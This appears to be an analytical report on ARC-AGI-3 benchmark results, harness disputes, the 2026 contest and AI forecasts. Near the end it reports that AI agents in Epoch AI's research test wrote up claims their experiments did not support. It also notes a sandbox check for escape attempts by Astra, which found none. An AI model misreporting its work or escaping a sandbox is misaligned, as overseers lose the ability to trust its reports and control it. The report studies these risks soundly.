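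In other runs, a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, based on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The game is about pushing shapes into matching places, but the first level happened to be winnable despite this mistake. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. Since ka59 has seven levels, this score implies a baseline of about 28 moves for the first level, only about nine fewer than Opus took.

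The ka59 error resembles a false positive in program search, except that a player can choose the next piece of evidence. Opus could have clicked somewhere that would test its theory, and the games are meant to elicit this kind of experiment.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when the theory was wrong, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more possibilities without committing to any. In the game ar25, where moves have a mirrored effect, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirroring but went on to consider whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

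### How people and machines learn new games

Cognitive scientists had studied this kind of learning before the foundation took it up. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) had 300 people play simple video games, with 20 players for each of 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They generally finished a game within 1,000 moves. ARC Prize credits this study as an inspiration for its scoring method.

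The researchers also built an agent, EMPA, that explores, models and plans. It considers possible rules for how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. Like the handwriting model of Lake and colleagues, it uses Bayes' theorem for ranking, but it treats all complete sets of rules as equally plausible at the start.

EMPA explores by making plans solely to bring together two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. To win, it simulates possible moves under the most probable rules and picks a promising sequence. Its learning efficiency, which combines the share of levels completed with the number completed per move, was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard program that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67. EMPA failed at many games when the researchers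 replaced its planned exploration with random moves.

EMPA's priors gave it a large advantage. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it expressed its rules in the same small language the games were written in. In that language, for example, objects can affect one another only by touching. It would need new vocabulary to describe a game like vc33, where the player changes things by clicking on them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in games that don't fit its set of possible rules.

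Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), with Chollet as a co-author, drew on such experiments in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* to propose a general way of testing AI. They want games that have hidden rules and a new structure, that ordinary people can pick up, and that vary in what the player must learn. They cite ARC-AGI-3 and the games from the 2021 study as examples. They warn that games become less novel as players gain experience, so a benchmark should keep generating new ones. ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed set of 135 games, and keeping some of them hidden protects their novelty only for a time.

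Another of their examples, AutumnBench, tests understanding separately from winning. The player first explores a small world with no goal. Then it must predict a hidden part of the picture, spot an event that breaks the rules, and plan. A test like this would have exposed Opus's false theory of ka59 before the second level did. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so a lucky win on an early level earns the same as a win with understanding, though early levels carry little weight in the score.

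Missing instructions can't be the only thing that holds models back, because models also struggle with games described to them. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games from app stores and gave the models a description of each. The best of seven models scored 8.5% of the human median over two minutes of play, even though the test paused the game every second so that slow models could keep up. The models did worst in games that demanded memory, planning or learning how the game works.

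Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Reason to Play*. They tested eight reasoning models on 12 games of the kind EMPA played and compared them with 32 people who learned the games in a brain scanner. The models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while DDQN needed far more. The models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, and people solved 75%. When they played a level again, several models repeated their first winning route, detours included, instead of taking a shorter one, though the largest models rarely did this. People needed a median of 32 moves for a repeat win, and the models needed between 45 and 88.

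These figures are far above the scores of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, even though the models were open-weight and not the strongest available. But the conditions were easier. The models received the objects' colours and positions as text, along with general hints about how such games work. They could also look back at every earlier move and their own reasoning about it. The games had simpler and more familiar mechanics, such as collecting a key while avoiding enemies. Botos and colleagues did not run their models on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences matters most.

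## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over test set-ups

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no language model scored as much as 1%, but by December one had scored 100%. The models improved a great deal, but their scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Since September the ARC Prize Foundation has reported results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it.

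| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

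The figures for the last three models come from Faisal, except Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists a single score per model. For the other two models it is the Provider Adapter score, so Fable's presumably is too.

In July Alberto noticed that Sol had scored about twenty times as much as GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, and that on this trend models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. They did so with the Provider Adapter, where the four newest models in the table score within 2.5 points of one another. On the Standard harness, the same models' scores span more than 30 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the Provider Adapter.

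### What each harness keeps between moves

A language model has no memory of earlier requests except what the harness sends it, and every move in ARC-AGI-3 takes at least one new request. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the foundation's harness sent in July. The harness sent a record of the model's past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, which is called rolling truncation. At one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells, that limit allowed about 42 screens, so on later levels the history no longer included the early moves from which the model had learned the controls.

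| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the model chooses to write | kept | kept |
| Private reasoning | discarded after each move | kept, in a form outsiders cannot read |
| History that has grown too long | oldest messages dropped (as of July) | older part replaced by a summary |

Replacing the older part with a summary is called compaction.

Suppose a game shows a grey bar, a red square and two buttons. Before its fifth move, the model reasons that the left button probably lengthens the bar and that the bar must reach the red square, so it plans to try the left button first. It presses the button and the bar grows. If the harness has kept the reasoning, the model starts its sixth move with its guess about the button confirmed and a plan for reaching the square. Otherwise, it has only a record that it pressed the button and the bar grew, and it must work out again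 what the bar is for. The note "left button = longer bar" would save some of that work, but the goal and the plan would be lost unless the model had written them down too.

OpenAI saw this in Sol's recorded games. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress, because it was interpreting the game from scratch every time. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the models have probably had little practice at putting everything they will need into short notes.

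### OpenAI's two settings

Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and won a round of Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. The company therefore ran Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of human play that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. This estimate is well below the "over 90%" that Alberto had assumed for people, and it fits with testers having left more than half of these games unfinished.

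The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was on the public games, which seem to be easier for models, and Opus 5's was on the semi-private ones. With the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised its semi-private score by the same factor as its public one, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize now calls them harder in its testing policy and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Sol's higher official score on the public games fits the older description.

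### Which settings are fair?

The foundation wants a common harness so that differences between scores reflect only the models. It also wants to keep human ingenuity out of the result, because a harness can contain so much knowledge of the games that the score mostly reflects its programmer's work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a list of mostly self-reported results, includes the foundation's own demonstration from April 2026, described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". It scored 95.3% on the public games when models without such help scored under 1%. The gains from a harness did not carry over between games in a test with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

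OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or with knowledge of its format built in, but accepted general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, provided that each result is reported with its settings and cost. The Decoder reads the reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Another complaint was that the foundation had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If that is right, the harness was less neutral in July than the foundation intended.

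The testing policy also supports an argument that OpenAI did not make. ARC Prize tries to test people and machines by exactly the same procedure. People remembered their earlier reasoning as they played, so a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between actions is closer to the human test in this respect than one that discards it.

ARC Prize has kept the Standard harness, arguing that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The model only has to decide what is worth writing down, which ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to do. This is a reasonable demand, but it means the harness tests note-taking as well as exploring and planning. The Provider Adapter's drawback is that ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves. Publishing both scores is probably the best available answer, as long as people do not mix them up.

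When GPT-6 Astra came out, a widely repeated comparison put its 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

### Twelve runs of one model

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

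| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

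The foundation does not average scores over several runs, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean little. The 99.9% score is the best of six results, though the worst is only three points lower.

Constantin's headline rests mainly on the bottom row. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The harness clearly matters a great deal, but the headline goes too far, because the same features took Sol, a weaker model, only to 38.3%. Many smaller models that are good at grid puzzles still fail at the games. According to ARC Prize, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solves 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 and scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 78.1% and scores 5.81%. Some of these may be Standard-harness scores, but a threefold gain like Sol's would still leave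 both models below 20%.

In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with a little (17.5%). One likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into the private reasoning, which is discarded after each move. But lost reasoning cannot explain why the two harnesses are more than 60 points apart in the bottom row, where there should have been hardly any reasoning to lose. That gap must come from how they handle the rest of the history, perhaps from compaction, which replaces old messages with summaries. Neither OpenAI's figures nor the foundation's separate the effect of compaction from that of retained reasoning.

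With the Provider Adapter, runs also became cheaper at every step from no reasoning to the maximum. A model that thinks longer before each move presumably needs fewer moves, and every move means paying to send it the long history again. The Provider Adapter presumably saved money for the same reason, even though it kept more context. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses.

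### How Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so the plan is to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to three, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to two, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to one. Another note pairs each control with its position on the screen, as in "rotate=(49,18)". In wa30, a single line records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

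Astra's notes list the controls, the state of the game and the order of the next moves in one place. Earlier models had failed to combine these. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, learned the controls of a painting game but never turned them into a plan. But Claude Opus 5 did something similar to Astra in July. The Decoder reports that it translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before. ARC Prize noticed the same habit in other models but found Astra's notes the most precise and dense. Density matters most with the Standard harness, where notes are the only part of its thinking that a model can carry over to its next move.

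With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished the level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player. A model may think as long as it likes between moves, while the human testers had a time limit and a bonus for finishing that did not depend on the number of moves, so they had good reason to try a few clicks and see what happened. Astra's result therefore shows that it needs less experience of a game than people used, which is what the benchmark was designed to measure, but it is weaker evidence of how many moves people would need if they were trying to use as few as possible.

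A strong model either fails to understand a game or understands it and then uses about as many moves as a person. Before the launch, the foundation's staff had thought that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than people to explore them. The squared penalty for extra moves therefore matters less than its designers supposed, at least for the strongest models.

### What a game costs

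The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize says it paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $13 an attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. (Its account of the human study puts the session fee at about $130.) Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per attempt. But people finished only 42% of their plays of the public games, while Astra finished nearly everything. At that rate, a game finished by a person costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost.

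ARC Prize also makes a much more extreme comparison, with the energy used by a human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. This is a poor match for Astra's $342, which is based on OpenAI's retail prices, and those have to cover hardware, staff and any profit as well as power. A like-for-like comparison would use the electricity that Astra consumed.

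All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $10,000, the limit in the foundation's testing policy for a single evaluation on the semi-private games.

### The open contest

The 2026 ARC Prize competition had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which 4,923 teams entered programs that ran offline with open models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, which nobody won.

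Halfway through the contest, at the end of June, the leading entry was "The Duck" by Tufa Labs. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on the contest's machine. ARC Prize explains that the entry's harness turns the state of the game into variables in a live Python session. The model reasons, writes and runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats. It can view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that picks out regions, and it chooses among these as needed.

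The Duck handles a long history by deleting the oldest messages, the method that OpenAI blamed for some of Sol's trouble. Deletion may do less harm here because a Python session can keep variables after the messages that created them are gone. Tufa Labs also found that the model played worse with the lab's hand-designed tools than when it improvised. The lab credited its gains to better models and the use of pictures.

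The second- and third-placed entries were simpler. Both showed screenshots to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, asked it for the next moves, and kept a running summary of what it had learned. The second-placed entry also stopped clicking on a kind of object once clicks on it had repeatedly done nothing. The third, "forge", could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run had all of this turned off. Its author warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to the contest score.

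Tufa Labs also won the final ranking in December, with 72.56%. Based on the margins reported in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative scored 71.16% and NVIDIA's team 59.30%. The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness, but the two are not directly comparable, because the contest used the private games rather than the semi-private ones and let entrants design their own harnesses. Still, the winning system runs offline and anyone can download it, whereas the best commercial models had scored under 1% in March.

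Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for the best paper with another approach to memory. Their agent keeps a record of everything it has seen and done, and searches that record with code when needed. Nothing has to be summarised in advance, so the agent can go back to a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. Its developers reported that a version from March scored 50.2% on the public games.

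Other developers have used such a record to test their agents' theories. In Ryan Brown's *Retrodict*, the agent logs every screen, and a proposed rule must reproduce the whole log before the agent may make a move based on it. A program search checks candidate programs against the demonstrations in the same way, but here the agent collects the examples itself. *Retrodict* scored 99.9% on the public games for $654 in July, before Astra came out. This result is also self-reported, and Brown could study the games in advance.

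ARC Prize has also tested Astra with tools of this kind. In a harness called PRO-LONG, the model could write and run its own programs, and it built a different set for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths. It then added one for the combat rules, one that predicted where the patrols would move, and a script that checked its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of Astra and its software.

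## What the cases show about general intelligence and AI forecasts

Most solvers of abstract puzzles succeed partly because people prepared them, though the amount of preparation varies enormously. The table compares seven cases.

| Solver | What was new to it | Feedback while solving | What people designed | Use on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | each puzzle's rule | runs programs on the demonstrations | 142 grid operations | none |
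| Barrett's network on matrices | the particular matrix | none | 1.2 million practice puzzles | failed on values outside its training range |
| GPT-4 on letter strings | the order of the alphabet | none | the prompt | a general model, but much worse with a shuffled alphabet |
| NVARC | each puzzle's rule | trains on the demonstrations | synthetic puzzles, augmentation, answer ranking | none, since it can write only grids |
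| TRM | each puzzle's rule | trains on the demonstrations | a network for small grids, a label per puzzle | the same design learned Sudoku, after separate training |
| Poetiq's loop with Gemini 3 Pro | each puzzle's rule | runs programs on the demonstrations | ARC-specific prompts and checks | the model is general, the solver is not |
| GPT-6 Astra on the games | controls, rules and goal | the screen after each move | general training and memory features | the same model writes software |

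Five of the seven systems do extra work on each new task. The 2020 winner and Poetiq's loop search for a program, NVARC and TRM adjust their weights, and Astra reasons and keeps notes. All five can also check their ideas. Barrett's network and GPT-4 could not check theirs, and both lost most of their score when the material changed. Seven hand-picked cases can't show that checking made the difference, but Poetiq's result is better evidence because its loop raised the score of an unchanged model.

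The solvers designed most specifically for ARC are the least useful on other tasks, and an ARC score alone doesn't show how specialized a solver is.

### Each version fell faster than the last

| Version | Released | Official score above 80% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024, o3-preview | about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think | 11 months |
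| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | 6 months |

On the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 lasted eight months, until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in November. The order of the benchmarks stays the same, but the step from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is less clear, because developers could try three of the games from July 2025. Counting from then gives 14 months, longer than ARC-AGI-2 lasted.

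*ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, yet AI beat the second version several times faster after its release, so difficulty for people does not explain the trend. Timing and effort explain more. ARC-AGI-1 came out before reasoning models were invented, whereas ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3-preview had shown what they could do. The 2020 contest drew 913 teams for $20,000 in prizes. By Faisal's count, the two contests of 2026 drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. Three intervals are weak evidence for how long a fourth version will last, especially since the designers choose how hard to make it.

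### What a perfect score leaves open

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each version of its benchmark measures what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between that standard and current AI. If ordinary people can learn a game and a model cannot, the model lacks a human ability and is not AGI. A model that does learn the game may still fail at another task people can learn, so its success does not show that it is AGI.

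Critics can fairly say that this moves the goalposts. The foundation openly accepts that the target moves, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. But a series of such tests can never confirm AGI. At most, the designers will some day fail to think of a task that people find easy and machines find hard, and that might only mean they had run out of ideas. Semafor's news story *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* went further than the designers by reporting that the benchmark would give such a warning, though it also quoted Chollet's more careful view that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI.

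In September ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. Much of what people learn to do has none of these properties.

### Does machine reasoning depend on knowledge of the field?

In spring 2026 the foundation also made a claim about how the models reason, and Astra casts more doubt on this one. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field only if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The paper says people's ability to reason, by contrast, does not depend on knowing the field, and concludes that even the latest models cover new fields poorly.

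The semi-private games seem to be a new field, since their mechanics mostly differ from those of the public games. Astra learned nearly all of them in about half the moves needed by people who succeeded at them. If it had no special preparation, then either the condition about knowledge is wrong, or it is so weak that general knowledge of objects, space and computer games satisfies it.

A defender of the claim can reply that OpenAI may have trained Astra on imitations of the games, whose format had been public for more than a year. *ARC-AGI-3* promises to discount gains from such training only "to the extent possible". However, ARC Prize reports no sign of such training, and imitations would help less with games unlike the public ones. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what Astra trained on.

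The condition about feedback holds up much better. Finishing a level is an unmistakable sign of success, and because the games are deterministic, a wrong prediction shows up on the next screen. Astra therefore succeeded in a field that meets this condition. The paper had also described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as well out of reach. Efficient adaptation arrived in the games within six months, but the games do not test innovation.

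### The case that the models learn in general

Some people think AGI is already here. Semafor reports that the physicist who invented the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had both said so while the best models still scored under 1% on the games. Later results give this view stronger support. One model, which its developer also sells for office work and programming, learned dozens of unfamiliar games without instructions. That seems to show at least some general learning ability.

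The foundation itself sees a link with mathematics. Faisal reports that it points to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In its view, this work draws on the same abilities as the games, namely acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Progress on ARC has also coincided with progress elsewhere. According to TBPN Digest's *arc prize launches arc agi v3 a game based agentic benchmark* (2026), Mike Knoop argued in March 2026 that the first version was beaten when reasoning models appeared and the second when models became able to work as coding agents.

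Abilities can improve together without being one ability, though, and companies were giving their models more computing, data and training in every field at once. Some of the smaller models solve most of ARC-AGI-2 but still fail at the games, which is evidence against a single ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models also struggled to get better at a complex board game with experience. Astra came out two months later and may do better.

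The clearest evidence of general ability is a model's score on a new kind of test before its developer could prepare for it. Models scored very badly when ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out, although they had just done well on the previous version. Launch scores are low partly because the designers look for tasks that current models can't do. A high score on the first day of a new version would be much stronger evidence than a high score six months later, but no model has scored well on the first day yet.

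### Rules, search and answers that nobody can check

Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues would want to know which rule a solver used before drawing conclusions from its score, since o3 used a rule other than the intended one in more than a quarter of its correct ConceptARC answers. In a game, a false theory is more likely to lead to wasted moves, so a high score on later levels is better evidence of understanding than a correct grid. The evidence is still indirect because, as Kim and Kim point out, a player may succeed either by revising a theory based on what it saw or by trying things until one works.

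Kim and Kim propose to tell understanding from mere searching by changing the evidence while the solver is at work. In the imaginary game where a player lengthens a bar to reach a red square, a tester could swap the two buttons halfway through. A player that understands the game should revise its belief about the buttons but still believe that the bar must reach the square, while a player that is merely searching might also win eventually, but its moves would change in no particular way. Kim and Kim look for changes that respond to the evidence that matters, affect only the relevant part of the solver's theory, and recur in similar cases. They also want every solver to have the same budget, because extra attempts can look like learning.

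In 2025, after o3-preview's result, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued that ARC tasks are a special type of problem that a solver can work out by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations it already has. They concluded that this kind of success is no basis for general intelligence, because most problems in the world don't come with a list of operations or a way to test solutions in advance.

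The first half of that argument was strong for the programs of 2020 and reasonable for a run that made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. mvakde, who regards ARC as an excellent benchmark, agrees that the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 contain every concept its evaluation tasks need. But pure search has not got far with the harder puzzles. Case and Danger's AlexNot solved 13% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, where language models now score over 90% at low cost. Blind trial and error does even worse in ARC-AGI-3, where each move counts against the player. A model can still search in its private reasoning, but it must first work out how the game behaves, which it isn't told.

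The second half has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence comes from what they call shadow evaluations, which give an agent the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public and require it to do the research itself. Expert reviewers rejected the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, and acknowledges that better training may overcome them.

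ARC can neither confirm nor refute this, because software checks every answer. The mathematics shows that a checkable problem need not be routine. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had found one in more than a century and a half. So the chasm, if there is one, separates problems whose solutions a machine can check from problems whose solutions someone has to judge, rather than old problems from new ones.

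OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI fit this only partly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. One would expect such code to be easier to check than the monitoring, so other things evidently matter too, perhaps the size of the code base or how much an agent must know about the company's systems.

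### Forecasts about ARC and what happened

Several people made dated predictions about ARC that can now be compared with events.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing | The released o3 scored 3%, and 14 months after the forecast another model scored 84.6% |
| December 2025 | ARC Prize: refinement loops would push AI reasoning further in 2026 | Loops set records early in the year, but by July models scored over 90% without outside software |
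| Before March 2026 | Foundation staff: models able to finish the games would still need many more moves than people | Astra needed about half as many |
| March 2026 | Knoop: ARC-AGI-3 would probably signal when agents could work well in open-ended, unfamiliar fields | Astra mastered the games in September, but agents still did badly in tests of open-ended research published between July and October |
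| July 2026 | Alberto: on the current trend, models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year | Astra did so in September with the Provider Adapter, while the best Standard score is 81.2% |

Chollet's forecast about o3 was right, but it was of little use a year later because it concerned only one model and the next ones were much better. The staff wrongly expected a lasting difference between people and machines. Alberto came closest by extending a line on a chart, although the line was based on very few results.

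Extrapolating the trend worked for the benchmark, but that is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts overestimate what AI can do in practice because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. He compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts of the length of task AI can complete, and finds a growing gap. At a success rate of 80%, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

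OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but the company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but they are less like real work.

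Chollet has changed his forecasts. In 2024 he said on a podcast that large language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing funding to them, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time remaining from about ten years to about five. At the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) ranked the invention of reasoning systems alongside that of language models, but held that AGI still needed new ideas.

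Chollet's 2024 view has turned out partly right. Language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in spring 2026. But reasoning models, which are language models with further training, have now mastered all three versions. The investment in language models is hard to call a detour, because the systems that solved his benchmarks grew out of it.

### Why people concerned with risk watch novel problem solving

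Developers can test a model for dangerous skills before releasing it, but only for the skills they think of. If a model can do only what it learned in training, a good set of tests will cover most of its abilities. A model that learns new skills while it works may do things that no test covered. This is the clearest reason to watch ARC scores as a warning sign, since they roughly measure how far a model's abilities in use can exceed those it showed in testing.

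Novel problem solving can also make a system safer. Kim and Kim argue that a system in changing conditions must be able to drop assumptions that no longer fit. They connect this ability with robustness, responsiveness to correction, and how easily people can audit the system, all of which matter for control. A model that ignores evidence against its theory of a game, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in ka59, might also ignore a person who says it has misunderstood a job. Kim and Kim note that adaptive reasoning is not the same as alignment. A model could revise its beliefs perfectly while pursuing a harmful goal, and ARC does not measure alignment.

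Many of the forecasts that alarm people rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Kapoor and colleagues doubt the model of progress behind most of these forecasts, and for that reason want to test them, to get early warning if the forecasts prove right. OpenAI says that governments should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant because it tests exploring, forming theories, choosing goals and planning, which research also involves. It does not test choosing which question is worth years of work or judging whether an answer is any good.

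Knoop argues that ARC serves as an early warning because it exposes a missing ability before that ability matters economically. The first version gave enough warning to be useful, since o3-preview's result came about a year before the coding agents that Knoop and *ARC-AGI-3* describe as the economic consequence. For the third version, the best score on the Standard harness rose from under 1% in May to 62.7% in September, so anyone who waited for that score to rise would have had a few months to act.

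The foundation's testers have started to look for misbehaviour as well as skill. They let Astra write and run programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and reported seeing no evidence that it tried to break out.

### Tests of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to measure whether AI can invent new machine learning methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents look for a new training method that improves a model as much as one from a recent human paper. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and spent thousands of dollars on computing.

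An agent's score is its method's gain as a percentage of the human method's gain. If the human method raised a model's result from 50 to 60, an agent whose method raised it to 51.5 would score 15%. Only the gain counts, so an agent could have done well with a completely different idea. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, and both write-ups included claims that the experiments did not support.

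Epoch AI's comparison is harsher than it sounds. It sets one agent with one budget against a successful paper from a field in which many people try many ideas and publish the ones that work. ARC-AGI-3 similarly compares players with the people who finished each level. A fairer comparison would be with what a typical researcher achieves given the same question, time and computing. Even by that standard, 2% would probably be a poor result.

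This kind of test also quickly becomes less useful as models learn the solution. Epoch AI found that two newer models already knew of the human method. They did better without fully solving the task, but their results are little evidence of whether they can invent a method. ARC's designers have the same problem with public puzzles, though they can write more. Someone testing invention has to find another good idea that no model has read about, which is why shadow evaluations use unpublished papers.

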